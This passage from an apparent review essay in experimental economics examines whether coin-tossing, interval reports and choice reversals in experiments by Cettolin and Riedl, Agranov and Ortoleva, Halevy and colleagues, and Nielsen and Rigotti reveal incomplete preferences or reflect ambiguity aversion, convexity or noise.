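Suppose a subject is sure that 45 of the balls in Urn B are winners. They prefer Urn A in rows where it holds more than 45 winning balls, and Urn B in rows where Urn A holds fewer. A coin toss gives them the better urn only half the time, so they have no reason to toss except in the one row, if any, where Urn A also holds exactly 45.

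The same limit applies to someone who follows maxmin expected utility. If they think that between 40 and 60 of the balls in Urn B are winners, they treat a draw from it as a 40% chance of winning. When Urn A holds 50 winning balls, the toss gives them at least a 45% chance, so they rank it above Urn B but below Urn A. The toss is as good as the better urn only in the row where Urn A holds 40.

The general reason is certainty independence, the axiom about mixing with a sure prospect that maxmin satisfies. Urn A counts as a sure prospect here because its odds don't depend on what is in Urn B. The argument has three steps:

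1. If preferences are complete and continuous, some known chance of winning, c, is exactly as good as Urn B.
2. Let p be the chance of winning with Urn A. By certainty independence, Urn B and the known chance c stay equally good when each is mixed with Urn A, so a coin toss between Urn A and Urn B is as good as one between Urn A and c.
3. That second toss wins with a chance of (p + c)/2, which lies between p and c. So the toss is worse than the better urn unless p equals c.

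Bewley's rule has no such limit. If a subject thinks that between 40 and 60 of the balls in Urn B are winners, they cannot rank the urns when Urn A holds 45, 50 or 55 winners. They also cannot rank the toss against either urn, so the rule allows them to toss in all three rows but doesn't predict that they will. Cettolin and Riedl also assume that people who cannot rank two options often like to hand over the choice, because they would find it hard to justify picking either one. Their method misses people with incomplete preferences who pick an urn anyway, and those whose range of beliefs is too narrow to cover two rows.

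### How often subjects tossed

Cettolin and Riedl kept 35 of the 55 subjects for their main analysis. Of these, 23% never chose the toss, 29% chose it once, and 48% chose it at least twice. More than a third chose it at least three times. The tosses were concentrated in the rows where the urns should be hardest to compare, with 40% of subjects tossing when Urn A held between 40 and 50 winning balls. Of those who tossed repeatedly, 83% did so in consecutive rows, as they would if they had a range of beliefs.

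When subjects did choose an urn, most preferred Urn A when it held 50 or more winning balls and Urn B when Urn A held 40 or fewer. They were therefore mildly averse to unknown odds, like most subjects in Ellsberg-style experiments.

The 20 people left out had all made a poor choice in the first or last row, where Urn A was certain to win or certain to lose. Some, for example, preferred Urn B to a sure €15. The result holds when they are included, since 58% of all 55 subjects tossed the coin at least twice. Cettolin and Riedl suggest that the poor choices may also reflect incomplete preferences, but under every theory described earlier, a person would rank a sure €15 above a gamble that might pay nothing. It seems more likely that many subjects misunderstood the task, which is worrying because more than a third of all subjects got at least one of its easiest questions wrong.

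The sample is also small. Of the 35 students, 17 tossed the coin repeatedly, so by our calculation the share among similar students could plausibly be anywhere from a third to nearly two-thirds.

### Mistakes, regret and distorted odds

Another problem is that subjects may have taken the middle option's label, "indifferent", to mean that the urns were close enough, just as people call lines of nearly equal length equal. To check this, Cettolin and Riedl gave 50 new subjects the same list with a sure €7.50 in place of Urn B. Adjacent rows still differed by five balls, or 75 cents in average winnings. If subjects had tossed the coin because they made mistakes or ignored small differences, they should have tossed it repeatedly here too.

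When Urn B's odds were known, 90% of the 40 subjects in the main analysis tossed the coin at most once, compared with about half when the odds were unknown. This difference is far too large to be due to chance. It is the study's strongest evidence that unknown odds matter, though it doesn't show by itself that vague beliefs are the reason.

The control also counts against regret as an explanation for repeated tossing. A subject might toss a coin to avoid blaming themselves for a bad choice. Cettolin and Riedl show that this could explain repeated tossing only if the toss removes regret and the pain of regret is stronger than the pleasure of being right. A person like that should also toss repeatedly between Urn A and €7.50. In Sautua's experiments, regret mattered as much as indecision, but his subjects started with one of the gambles, which may make it easier to regret a switch.

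A further possibility is that people distort probabilities. If 40% and 45% feel the same to someone, Urn A can seem equal to Urn B in both rows. Each subject therefore also compared 33 lotteries with lists of sure amounts, and Cettolin and Riedl used the answers to fit a standard curve:

w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^γ).

Here w(p) is the weight a person gives to a chance p. At γ = 1 the weight equals the chance, and smaller values flatten the middle of the curve. Cettolin and Riedl calculated that γ would have to be 0.2 or less for neighbouring rows to feel nearly identical, with weights about one percentage point apart. The average γ among repeated tossers was 0.39, and only 3 of the 17 were at or below 0.2. The cutoff is a matter of judgment, since even at 0.39 the weights for 40% and 45% differ by only two points (our arithmetic). But if distorted odds caused the repeated tossing, they should have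 caused it in the control too.

### Raising the prize

In a third experiment, with 53 new subjects, the prize for Urn B rose from €15 to €20, while Urn A still paid €15. Suppose a risk-neutral subject thinks that between 33 and 47 of the balls in Urn B are winners. In the first experiment, this subject could not rank the urns when Urn A held 35, 40 or 45 winning balls. With the higher prize, Urn B is worth as much as an Urn A with 44 to 63 winning balls, so the unranked rows are 45, 50, 55 and 60. The theory predicts that people will toss a coin more often, and in rows where Urn A has more winning balls.

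After excluding 15 people who made poor choices in the end rows, Cettolin and Riedl found that about 60% of subjects tossed at least twice. Subjects tossed 2.6 times on average, compared with 2.1 in the first experiment, but the difference could easily be due to chance. They were more likely to toss than in the first experiment when Urn A held 55 or 60 winning balls. Each of these two increases was barely statistically significant on its own, but the researchers tested every row in the list. When they included all the subjects, the data no longer confirmed the predictions.

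Even a clear shift would not have been strong evidence for incomplete preferences. A better prize makes Urn B more attractive to everyone, so anyone who tosses the coin when the urns seem close, for whatever reason, will toss it in rows where Urn A is also more attractive.

In the combined data from the two experiments with unknown odds, women were more likely than men to toss repeatedly. Men made up 33% of the repeated tossers and 73% of the others. Nielsen and Rigotti also found that women reported more gaps. But when Cettolin and Riedl included everyone, gender no longer clearly predicted how often a subject tossed.

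### A complete ranking that favours the coin

Completeness does not require certainty independence, so someone who violates certainty independence can rank every pair of gambles and still prefer tossing a coin to choosing either urn. Suppose Ben thinks the colleague filled Urn B with balls of a single colour, so it holds either 100 winning balls or none, and he considers the two cases equally likely. Ben dislikes gambles whose chance of winning depends heavily on which case is true. To value a gamble, he takes the square root of its chance of winning in each case, averages the two roots, and squares the result.

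For Urn B, the roots are 1 and 0. Their average is ½, which squares to ¼, so Ben considers Urn B as good as a known 25% chance. With 30 winning balls in Urn A, tossing a coin to choose an urn gives him a 65% chance of winning if Urn B is full of winning balls and a 15% chance if it has none. By his rule, that is as good as a known 35.6% chance, which is better than either urn. The table gives the known chance that he considers as good as each option.

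| Urn A | Urn B | Coin toss | Best option |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 25% | 23.3% | Urn B |
| 20% | 25% | 29.7% | Coin toss |
| 30% | 25% | 35.6% | Coin toss |
| 40% | 25% | 41.2% | Coin toss |
| 50% | 25% | 46.7% | Urn A |

In the experiment's list, Ben would toss the coin in six consecutive rows, from 15 to 40 winning balls. Economists call preferences like his convex, meaning that a mixture of two options is at least as good as the worse of them. For Ben, the mixture can be better than either option, because the toss makes his chance of winning depend less on what is in Urn B. Maxmin preferences are also convex, but people who have them look only at the worst case. A toss with Urn A does not help them, because Urn A is no better in the worst case than in any other.

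Ben gains from the toss only if he treats the toss and the urn as one gamble, with the urn's contents settled before the toss. *Randomize at your own Risk* points out that the worry about paying for one randomly drawn decision rests on similar assumptions. If Ben also combined all 21 rows into one gamble, he could spread his risk by choosing Urn B in some rows and Urn A in the others, and would have reason to toss in at most one row (our calculation). So convex preferences explain repeated tossing only if people combine the coin with the urn but consider each row separately.

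### Would people pay for the toss?

An earlier version of the study described repeated tossing as inconsistent with complete preferences. In the journal version, *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl (2019) say only that it is inconsistent with complete preferences that satisfy certainty independence. They also report a new experiment to separate people like Ben from people whose preferences are incomplete.

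This experiment measured how much subjects would pay to toss the coin, as Halevy and colleagues explain. If Ben's preferences are complete and he tosses in several rows, he must strictly prefer the toss in nearly all of them, so he should be willing to pay something for it. When Urn A holds 30 winning balls, the toss raises his chance of winning €15 by 5.6 percentage points, which is worth about 84 cents on average. Someone who tosses only because they cannot rank the urns does not think the toss is better than either urn, so they may refuse to pay anything. Cettolin and Riedl therefore treat a refusal to pay as a sign of incomplete preferences.

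Among the people whose repeated tossing needed explaining, about half behaved in a way that fit only incomplete preferences, about a third in a way that fit only a liking for randomisation, and the rest in a way that fit both. If about half of all subjects toss repeatedly, as in the first experiment, we calculate that roughly a quarter of all subjects fit only incomplete preferences. Including those who fit both explanations raises the share to about a third.

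Willingness to pay is an imperfect way to separate the two groups. When Urn A holds 40 winning balls, the toss is worth only about 18 cents to Ben, so he would refuse to pay 20 cents for it and could look like someone who cannot rank the urns. A person who cannot rank them may also pay a little to avoid deciding, and so be put in the wrong group. Bewley's rule allows this. If a subject thinks Urn B could hold between 40 and 60 winning balls and Urn A holds 50, a toss that costs ten cents is still better than Urn A under some of the probabilities they consider.

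### Mixing when the odds are known

Ben's reason for tossing a coin disappears when he knows all the odds. Yet in experiments by Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva, many people randomised between gambles with stated probabilities. In one of their earlier studies, subjects knew they would answer the same question several times, and many still gave different answers, especially when the gambles were hard to compare.

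Agranov and Ortoleva, in *Ranges of Randomization*, measured how common this behaviour is among students at the University of California, Irvine. In each row of a price list, subjects entered a whole number from 0 to 10 that set their odds of receiving each of the two options. Entering 0 or 10 gave them one option for certain, and 5 was a fair coin toss. The results below cover the 148 subjects, out of 165, who never chose a plainly worse option. The last two columns are averages for those who mixed (entered 1 to 9) in more than one row.

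| Fixed option | Option that improves | Mixed in more than one row | Range of x over which they mixed | Rows in which they mixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Even chance of $20 or nothing | $x for sure | 72% | $5.30 to $11.90 | 9.3 of 19 |
| $18 for sure | Even chance of $x or nothing | 74% | $28.40 to $44.70 | 12.7 of 23 |
| Even chance of $22 or nothing | Even chance of $x or $4 | 64% | $15.10 to $19.40 | 8.6 of 17 |

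In total, 79% of subjects mixed in more than one row of at least one list. Even when Agranov and Ortoleva counted only mixtures that gave each option at least a 40% chance, 53% of subjects mixed in more than one row of the first list, over an average range of $8.30 to $10.90. Expected utility cannot explain mixing in more than one row, because it places the value of a mixture between the values of the two options and so allows mixing only where they are equally good.

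These results are hard to reconcile with Cettolin and Riedl's control, a very similar task in which only 10% tossed more than once between an urn with known odds and a sure sum. But Cettolin and Riedl offered only a fair toss, and subjects had to declare themselves indifferent to get it, whereas Agranov and Ortoleva offered a neutral scale with nine different mixtures. Permana (2020), who offered an even draw under the label "I am not sure what to choose", also found little randomising. So the share of people who mix depends heavily on how the experimenter offers the mixture. This makes Cettolin and Riedl's 48% a poor estimate of how many people have incomplete preferences, but it doesn't undermine their comparison between known and unknown odds, since both groups saw the same kind of label.

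Some subjects may have used the scale to show how confident they were, not because they wanted a random outcome. Agranov and Ortoleva think their subjects meant what they entered, because the numbers changed in an orderly way down the list and mixing over such wide ranges would be costly for someone who didn't want to mix. But confidence ratings would be just as orderly, and the cost was small. A risk-neutral subject who entered 5 when choosing between the first lottery and $6 gave up $2 on average if that row counted, but the chance that it counted was 1 in 228, so the expected cost was less than a cent (our arithmetic). Agranov, Healy and Nielsen provide better evidence against simple confusion, since most of the randomising in their experiments persisted after explicit training.

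### Convex preferences or gaps?

In the first list, 73% of the subjects with a range were still mixing when the sure amount was above $10, the lottery's average payoff. A risk-averse person would not do this. For example, a fair toss between the lottery and a sure $11 averages only $10.50, so a risk-averse person would rather take the $11. Yet when the same subjects had to pick one option in an ordinary price list, their choices were typically risk-averse. Agranov and Ortoleva suggest that people may be unsure whether to be risk-averse at all. In Aumann's theory, their set of utility functions would include both risk-seeking and risk-averse ones.

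The forced choices fit this reading. In the first list, 82% fell inside the range over which the person had mixed, as did 75% in the second and 67% in the third. They tended to fall near the more cautious end of the narrower range in which subjects gave each option at least a 40% chance. People who are unsure may therefore toss a coin if allowed, and otherwise choose cautiously.

Complete preferences can also produce mixing with known odds, but only if they are convex in a fairly strong way. Cautious expected utility, a well-known model, values each lottery at the lowest sure amount that any of a person's utility functions would treat as equally good. Under this model, people can prefer some mixtures of lotteries, but they cannot prefer mixing a lottery with a sure amount, as most subjects did in the first list. Some versions of prospect theory do allow that preference. A mixture of lotteries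 is itself a lottery over lotteries, which people usually dislike, so their liking for mixtures would have to outweigh that dislike. However, someone who tosses a coin merely to settle a hard choice may not think of it as a more complicated gamble.

The questionnaires give some support to both readings. Agranov and Ortoleva's subjects mainly said they wanted to randomise or wanted the computer to decide. Agranov and Ortoleva also cite a study by Dwenger, Kübler and Weizsäcker in which regret explained the answers of only a small group, while most answers pointed to incomplete preferences.

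Adeney designed an experiment to separate two explanations for the mixtures, convex attitudes to risk and incomplete preferences. Adeney found some evidence for each, but together they accounted for only a small proportion of the mixtures compared with stochastic choice, in which people's answers vary at random.

The two readings may also be compatible. When Urn A holds 30 winning balls, Ben prefers it to Urn B, but he prefers a toss between the two urns to Urn A. If we mix each urn half and half with Urn A, his ranking reverses, because Urn A mixed with itself is still Urn A. Agranov and Ortoleva describe a way to derive a more robust ranking from preferences like his, by keeping only the comparisons that stay the same when both options are mixed with any third option. That ranking leaves Ben's two urns unranked, even though he can choose between them. A theorist can also start with incomplete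 preferences and derive complete, convex ones by assuming that the person is cautious whenever they have to choose. To answer this objection, an experimenter who wants to show that preferences are incomplete needs to find behaviour that no complete and convex ranking allows, which Halevy and colleagues set out to do.

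## Can complete preferences with ambiguity aversion explain the same behaviour?

Ben could rank every pair of gambles but still preferred a coin toss to either urn. Halevy and colleagues worked out which answers people like him could give in an experiment, so that any other answer would count against complete preferences. They then ran it with 218 students. Few of the students' intervals fitted the standard models of ambiguity aversion, and in about a sixth of all rounds the students gave an interval and their answers fell outside even the loosest limits. But many of those answers don't fit Bewley's theory either.

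### Betting on shapes

In each round, the students saw two shapes, such as two squares, and one was larger than the other. Bet L paid 30 Canadian dollars if the left shape was larger, and bet R paid the same if the right shape was larger. The students answered three questions on one screen:

- What is the chance that the left shape is larger? Subjects could give a single number or an interval.
- What is the chance that the right shape is larger? Again, they could give a number or an interval.
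- How many of 100 balls should go to L, and how many to R? The computer drew one ball, which decided the bet.

The payment for the first two questions extends the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure. Suppose a subject answers 45% to 55% for L, and the computer has drawn a random number *r* between 0 and 100. If *r* is above 55, the subject gets a lottery with an *r*% chance of winning the $30. If *r* is below 45, they get bet L. If *r* is from 45 to 55, a fair coin decides between the lottery and L. The interval is therefore the range of known chances at which the subject would rather toss a coin than choose.

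In this design, only beliefs can be vague. The only possible outcomes are $30 and nothing, so even a subject who is unsure how much risk to take will rank the options by their chance of winning. The researchers also know which shape is larger, so they can check whether subjects understood the task.

The subjects were University of Toronto undergraduates who took part online in late 2021. Three of the 12 rounds they completed were checks. In one, the shapes were hidden, and subjects had been told in the instructions that either side was equally likely to have the larger shape. In the other two, the difference was easy to see.

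### What complete preferences allow

The table shows how four kinds of people would answer. We calculated Ben's answers from his square-root rule, assuming he thinks each shape is equally likely to be larger. For the last row, we assumed that a person following Bewley's rule tosses the coin whenever they cannot rank the bet and the lottery.

| Person | Answer for L | Answer for R | Sum of the upper bounds |
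| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sure that L has a 60% chance | 60% | 40% | 100% |
| Maxmin, with a range of 40% to 60% | 40% | 40% | 80% |
| Ben | 12.5% to 42.7% | 12.5% to 42.7% | 85.4% |
| Bewley, with a range of 40% to 60% | 40% to 60% | 40% to 60% | 120% |

Ben and the person in the last row, who follows Bewley's rule, both report intervals, but Ben's are much lower. He dislikes not knowing which bet will win, so he would give up either bet for a lottery with less than an even chance of winning. The other person has no such dislike, and their intervals match their range of beliefs.

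Halevy and colleagues based a test on this difference. They assume that preferences are complete and convex and satisfy a weaker version of certainty independence. Suppose someone prefers a coin toss between a gamble f and a known 30% chance to a toss between a gamble g and the same 30% chance. Under weak certainty independence, they still prefer the toss with f if both 30% chances become 60%. Unlike full certainty independence, the weaker version allows people to gain from mixing a gamble with a sure prospect. Maxmin preferences satisfy the weaker version, as do variational preferences, a more flexible model that gives implausible probabilities less weight.

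Let uL and uR be the upper bounds of a subject's answers for L and R. Under these assumptions,

uL + uR ≤ 1.

In the proof, ½L + ½z means a coin toss between L and a lottery with a known chance z of winning. If the upper bounds added up to more than 1, we could pick zL and zR, at or just below those bounds, that also add up to more than 1.

1. At these chances the subject accepts the toss although they could have had the lottery alone. So ½L + ½zL is at least as good as zL, and ½R + ½zR is at least as good as zR.
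2. By weak certainty independence, we can replace the part that both sides share. So ½L + ½zR and ½R + ½zL are each at least as good as ½zL + ½zR.
3. By convexity, an equal mixture of those two tosses is also at least as good as ½zL + ½zR. This mixture contains L and R in equal parts, and one of them must win, so its chance of winning is exactly ¼ + ¼(zL + zR).
4. People prefer a higher chance of winning, so ¼ + ¼(zL + zR) must be at least ½(zL + zR). That is impossible if zL and zR add up to more than 1.

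A small addition to the first step covers subjects who give single numbers.

Ben violates weak certainty independence, though his answers happen to respect this bound. To cover people like him in general, Halevy and colleagues also derived a looser bound that needs only convexity:

½ · ((uL + uR)/2 + ½) ≥ the smaller of uL and uR.

The proof does not use the replacement in step 2. Each toss from step 1 is at least as good as the lower of the two known chances, so by convexity the mixture of the tosses is too.

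Suppose a subject answers 45% to 55% for both bets. The upper bounds add up to 1.10, so the first bound fails. The left side of the second bound is ½ · (0.55 + 0.50) = 0.525, which is less than 0.55, so it fails too. The subject accepts a toss between L and a 55% chance, and one between R and a 55% chance. Together, these tosses give a 52.5% chance, so someone with complete and convex preferences would have to think 52.5% at least as good as 55%.

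The answers must also agree with how the subject divides the balls. An equal split between L and R wins with a known 50% chance. A subject who puts all 100 balls on L therefore thinks L is at least as good as a 50% chance, so the lower bound of their interval for L should be at least 50%. If they put 75 balls or fewer on L, the lower bound should be at most 50%. These two conditions apply to all complete and convex preferences. If preferences also satisfy weak certainty independence, the upper bound for L must be at least 50% when the subject puts 75 or more balls on L, and at most 50% when they put 50 or fewer on it.

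We call preferences that pass all the tests, including weak certainty independence, the multiple-prior class. The convex class is larger because it drops that axiom. The sliders moved in whole percentage points, so the researchers allowed about one percentage point of slack.

### How often subjects broke the bounds

In 59% of rounds, subjects gave a single number for each bet. Nearly all of these answers fitted subjective expected utility, which explained 53% of all rounds. In 31% of rounds, subjects were certain which shape was larger, and in 21% they gave both bets exactly 50%.

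Subjects reported at least one interval in the other 41% of rounds. Choices violated the multiple-prior class in 90% of these rounds and the convex class in 43%. Violations of the convex bound in these rounds averaged 14 percentage points, well above the slack. Halevy and colleagues wrote in 2023 that choices outside expected utility were "usually" incompatible with general models of complete preferences. They changed this to "often" in the 2025 version, which fits the 43% better.

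Most subjects violated each class at least once:

| Violations | Multiple-prior class, all 218 | Multiple-prior class, 114 who passed every check | Convex class, all 218 | Convex class, 114 who passed every check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In at least 1 round | 84% | 76% | 73% | 62% |
| In at least 3 rounds | 66% | 54% | 42% | 30% |
| In at least 5 rounds | 55% | 39% | 19% | 8% |

The 42% of subjects with three or more violations are better evidence than the 73% with at least one, because even occasional mistakes would give many people at least one violation in 12 rounds. In the two rounds where the difference was easy to see, 5.5% and 7.3% of subjects violated the convex class, presumably by mistake. If everyone had a 6% chance of such a mistake in each round, independent of the other rounds, about half would have at least one violation, but only 3% would have three or more (our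 arithmetic). However, people may make more mistakes when the shapes are hard to compare.

Halevy and colleagues also used the answers to examine why subjects randomised between the two bets, which they did in 63% of rounds. In 32% of those rounds, subjects had given both bets exactly 50%, so indifference explains the mixing. Another 38% fitted the convex class, so a wish to hedge could explain the mixing there. The remaining 30% fitted neither explanation.

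The researchers call this 30% a lower bound on incomplete preferences, because someone with incomplete preferences can also give answers that the convex class allows. But in about 4% of the rounds with mixing, subjects gave single numbers that fitted neither expected utility nor the convex class. These look more like mistakes, because single-number answers show no sign of incomplete preferences. That leaves about 26% in which subjects reported an interval and violated the convex class.

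### Are these violations really gaps?

The multiple-prior and convex classes fail for different reasons. In rounds with an interval, the upper bounds added up to more than multiple-prior preferences allow 87% of the time, which alone rules out that class in most cases. They broke the looser bound for convex preferences in only 18% of rounds with an interval, and in 8% among subjects who passed every check.

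Most violations of the convex class come instead from the way subjects divided the balls. We calculate that in at least 59% of the rounds with an interval that violated the class, the subject's whole interval for one shape was above 50%, but they put at least 25 balls on the other. For example, a subject might say that the left shape has a 60% to 80% chance of being larger, then put 70 balls on L and 30 on R.

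Bewley's rule doesn't explain this behaviour either. Under that rule, a subject whose whole range for L is above 50% prefers L and should put all 100 balls on it. A more likely explanation is that some people divided the balls in proportion to their confidence, which psychologists call probability matching. This lowers their chance of winning. If the left shape has a 70% chance of being larger, putting 70 balls on L wins 58% of the time, while putting all 100 on L wins 70% of the time. For one pair of rectangles, Halevy and colleagues report that subjects with higher intervals for a shape also tended to put more balls on it, as they would if they were matching.

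The strongest evidence for gaps therefore comes from the rounds in which the intervals broke the convex bound, which were 18% of rounds with an interval and about 7% of all rounds. But this test misses many people. A subject who follows Bewley's rule and has a range of beliefs 20 points wide breaks the bound only if the middle of the range is within five points of 50% (our calculation). The test cannot distinguish someone with a range of 50% to 70% from someone with complete and convex preferences.

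### Giving up completeness or independence

Models of ambiguity aversion weaken independence to keep completeness, and Bewley's rule does the reverse. The two approaches make different predictions here, so data can help decide between them.

Bewley's inertia assumption doesn't apply here because there was no status quo, so Halevy and colleagues assumed that people who cannot rank two options randomise. Under this assumption, a subject who answers 40% to 70% for L should answer 30% to 60% for R, and the average of the four bounds is 50% however wide the intervals are. In the multiple-prior class, the average must fall as the intervals get wider, and is at most 35% if both are 30 points wide.

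The data are much closer to Bewley's prediction. In rounds with an interval, the average of the four bounds was between 49% and 51% about half the time, and it did not fall as the intervals widened. The intervals were about 27 points wide on average, so by Bewley's rule the upper bounds should add up to about 127%, and the actual sum averaged 126%. Halevy and colleagues conclude that the multiple-prior class may fail more because of completeness than because of weak certainty independence. They add that they did not design the experiment to test Bewley's theory.

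The fit is worse for individual answers. The researchers used a subject's interval for one shape to predict the interval for the other. The average error was between zero and about 1.4 points because errors in opposite directions cancelled, but the typical prediction missed by 10 to 12 points regardless of direction, which is a lot for intervals about 27 points wide.

The averages might also come out at 50% for a simpler reason. The on-screen question was about the chance that each shape was larger, and the instructions allowed subjects to leave a gap between the sliders to report "a range of confidences". A subject who read this as a request for a margin of error would give complementary intervals for L and R, even if they had complete preferences and would never want to toss a coin. The sliders also started at 0 and 100, so subjects had to move them together to report a single number.

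Subjects lose very little money by reporting an interval instead of a single probability. A subject who is sure of a single probability but reports a 27-point interval centred on it loses about 27 cents on average if that question determines their payment. But the experiment paid for only one of its 72 questions, so the expected loss is less than half a cent (our calculation). Under each slider, subjects saw what their answer would mean for their payment, and this text changed as they moved the slider. This makes misunderstanding less likely, but it gives subjects little reason to avoid an interval if they feel unsure.

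Other experiments suggest that violations of independence explain some of this behaviour. In *A Test of (Weak) Certainty Independence*, König-Kersting, Kops and Trautmann tested certainty independence and weak certainty independence directly and found that people's sensitivity to ambiguity conflicted with both. So when subjects' upper bounds add up to more than 1, they may have complete preferences that violate weak certainty independence. Bewley's theory has the same problem because it assumes full independence, which is a stronger requirement. Only the bound for convex preferences avoids this problem.

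The subjects also showed little sign of the ambiguity aversion that the multiple-prior models describe. Someone who follows maxmin can report single numbers that add up to less than 100%, but subjects' answers did this and fitted maxmin in only 0.5% of rounds. In contrast, most people in Ellsberg's examples preferred known odds, and Cettolin and Riedl's subjects were mildly averse to unknown ones. Halevy and colleagues defend the use of shapes by citing a 2025 study by de Clippel and others, in which people's valuations of perceptual tasks were closely related to their ambiguity aversion. Still, models of ambiguity aversion might do better with urns than they did with shapes.

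### Mistakes and misunderstandings

Violations do not seem to come mainly from subjects who misunderstood the instructions. Of the 90 subjects who answered at least four of the five quiz questions correctly at the first attempt, 63% violated the convex class at least once and 36% did so in three or more rounds, compared with 73% and 42% of all subjects. Subjects had to answer each quiz question correctly before they could continue, so even those who did badly at first had seen the right answers.

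Subjects also weren't rushing. Their median time to finish moving the sliders was 39.6 seconds in rounds that violated the convex class and 34.6 seconds in the others. For the multiple-prior class, the medians were 42.5 and 31.0 seconds. Tiredness doesn't explain the violations either. Among subjects who did these rounds after 12 rounds of another task, 74% violated the convex class at least once, almost the same as in the whole sample.

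Small slider errors also make little difference to the result for the multiple-prior class. When Halevy and colleagues counted only rounds in which the upper bounds added up to 110% or more, 74% of subjects still had at least one such round and 51% had at least three.

Intervals might appear only because L and R are exact opposites, so that one wins whenever the other loses. In the 12 rounds of the other task, the chance of winning a bet on a shape equalled the share of its surrounding circle that the shape covered, so both bets could be good or bad at once. Subjects reported intervals in 87% of these rounds, more often than with L and R, but the intervals were narrower, averaging 18 points. The researchers could not derive equally sharp limits for this task, so it shows only that people report intervals in other settings too.

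### Treating each question separately

The proofs assume that subjects answer each question as if it were the only one. If they consider the questions about L and R together, they can use one bet to hedge the other. This is a concern because *Randomize at your own Risk* estimates that about half of the ambiguity-averse subjects in its experiment combined their choices.

To encourage subjects to treat questions separately, Halevy and colleagues told them that the computer had already picked the question that would count. They also worked out that if a subject does combine the two questions, the multiple-prior class allows the intervals for L and R to touch but not overlap. For example, 60% to 70% for L and 30% to 40% for R would be possible, but 45% to 55% for both would not. Bewley's rule predicts an overlap whenever the range of beliefs includes probabilities on both sides of 50%. The subjects'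 intervals overlapped about 80% of the time when the rule predicted an overlap and about 15% of the time when it predicted none.

On the interval questions alone, 61% of subjects broke both the limits for separate answers and the limits for combined answers, each in at least one round. But the two violations could occur in different rounds, so a subject who combined the questions in only some rounds could break both limits. The limits for combined answers also rely on weak certainty independence, so this check does not cover the wider convex class.

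A subject might instead combine all the possible random numbers within one question. If they also calculate the overall odds correctly, they will never report an interval, because a single number in the middle gives them a better chance of winning. The test would then count their preferences as complete even if they aren't, which makes the estimate of gaps too low.

The proofs also assume that people see an equal mixture of L and R as a 50% chance. The round with hidden shapes partly tests this, since its odds were also fifty-fifty. In that round, 70% of subjects answered exactly 50% for both bets. Of these, 80% still violated the multiple-prior class in at least one round, and 59% did so in three or more.

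### Could transitivity or convexity be at fault?

A violation shows that at least one of the assumptions is false, but it need not be completeness. Halevy and colleagues kept the other assumptions weak. Instead of full transitivity, they assume only that if f is at least as good as g, then any gamble with a higher chance of winning than f, whichever shape is larger, is better than g. Likewise, f is better than any gamble with a lower chance of winning than g, whichever shape is larger. People could violate this principle, but it is hard to see why they would do so deliberately when the only prize is $30.

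The convexity assumption is easier to doubt. The proofs do not apply to someone with complete preferences who likes some mixtures and dislikes others, so the results cannot rule out every complete ranking. But people who simply enjoy ambiguity are probably rare here, since only 0.3% of rounds had single numbers that added up to more than 100% and no mixing between the bets. The assumption also suits the theory that the researchers wanted to test, because convexity is the usual explanation of why someone with complete preferences would randomise.

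### Regret and a taste for randomising

Halevy and colleagues also considered two explanations that do not depend on ambiguity aversion. One is minimax regret, which Savage discussed in 1951. A person works out how far each option could fall short of the best alternative across a range of probabilities, then chooses the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. These shortfalls depend on which options are available, so the rule doesn't give one fixed ranking of all gambles.

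Suppose a person thinks the left shape has a 35% to 65% chance of being larger, and can either bet on it or take a lottery with a 50% chance of winning. Whichever they choose, the other option could have been up to 15 percentage points better. Tossing a coin to decide halves this possible regret to 7.5 points, so they toss. If the lottery's chance rises to 60%, the possible regret is at most 5 points from taking the lottery but up to 12.5 from tossing, so they take the lottery. They toss only when the lottery's chance is between 45% and 55%, the middle third of their range.

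A person who follows this rule can therefore never report an interval wider than about 33 points, and intervals near 0% or 100% must be even narrower. For example, an interval of 60% to 85% would have to be the middle third of a range from 35% to 110%, which is impossible. The rule cannot produce 73% of the intervals that subjects reported.

The other explanation is that people like randomising for its own sake. In a model by Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki, the benefit of randomising depends only on the probability of picking each option, not on what the options are. People in this model randomise whenever the options are close enough in value. If they give a single number in one round, they must have turned down a coin toss between the bet and a lottery only one percentage point worse. Randomising is then worth very little to them, so they should never randomise over a wide range in another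 round. Yet many subjects gave single numbers in some rounds and wide intervals in others.

Halevy and colleagues suggest instead that people toss a coin to get through a choice they find difficult. But Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025), in *Beyond Noise*, found that when people chose repeatedly between the same lotteries, the difficulty of the task did not explain how often they randomised. That depended more on conflicts between prominent features of the lotteries, such as the probabilities of the most extreme outcomes. Both findings may be right for their own settings, because a lottery can have such conflicts even when its odds are known, whereas a bet on which shape is larger has only one prize and one unknown chance.

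## Are reversed and inconsistent choices hidden incompleteness or noise?

People who find it hard to choose between two gambles can show it if they are allowed to toss a coin or answer "don't know", but if they must pick one, the only sign may be that they pick the other next time. Nielsen and Rigotti's subjects ranked every pair twice, once with "don't know" available and once as a forced choice, and 98% of them either reported a gap in their preferences or contradicted themselves. If the contradictions come from gaps that people don't notice, almost none of them have complete preferences. But people with complete preferences also contradict themselves when they misread a question or misjudge two gambles they value almost equally.

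### From 14% of answers to 98% of people

When subjects had stated a strict preference in the four-answer format, their forced choice reversed it 14% of the time. Of all subjects, 95% made at least one such reversal, and 98% either made one or reported a gap in their preferences.

Nielsen and Rigotti call the reversals "indirectly revealed" incompleteness. Kfir Eliaz and Efe Ok proposed in 2006 that people may choose any option that isn't clearly worse than another. Someone who cannot rank two gambles may then pick one today and the other tomorrow.

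Noise alone would produce almost the same figure. Subjects stated a strict preference in about 45 of the 48 questions on average. If each of those answers had an independent 14% chance of being reversed, only about one person in a thousand would have no reversals (our arithmetic). Even with a 5% chance per answer, 90% of people would have at least one. So we cannot tell from the 98% figure whether people have hidden gaps in their preferences or just make occasional mistakes.

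Occasional mistakes could account for the average reversal rate, though not for the differences between questions. If subjects gave the wrong answer 7.6% of the time in each format, their two answers would disagree 14% of the time. Even when one gamble was plainly better, about one answer in ten was wrong, although some of those answers may have been ties or "don't know" rather than reversed rankings.

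### Preferences that go round in circles

Nielsen and Rigotti could check for intransitive choices because subjects compared each gamble with both (9, 11) and (14, 2), and compared these two with each other. For example, someone might prefer (8, 17) to (9, 11), (9, 11) to (14, 2), and (14, 2) to (8, 17). In forced choice, 4.0% of triples were intransitive. In the four-answer format, the rate was 1.7% counting only strict preferences and 3.3% counting ties as well.

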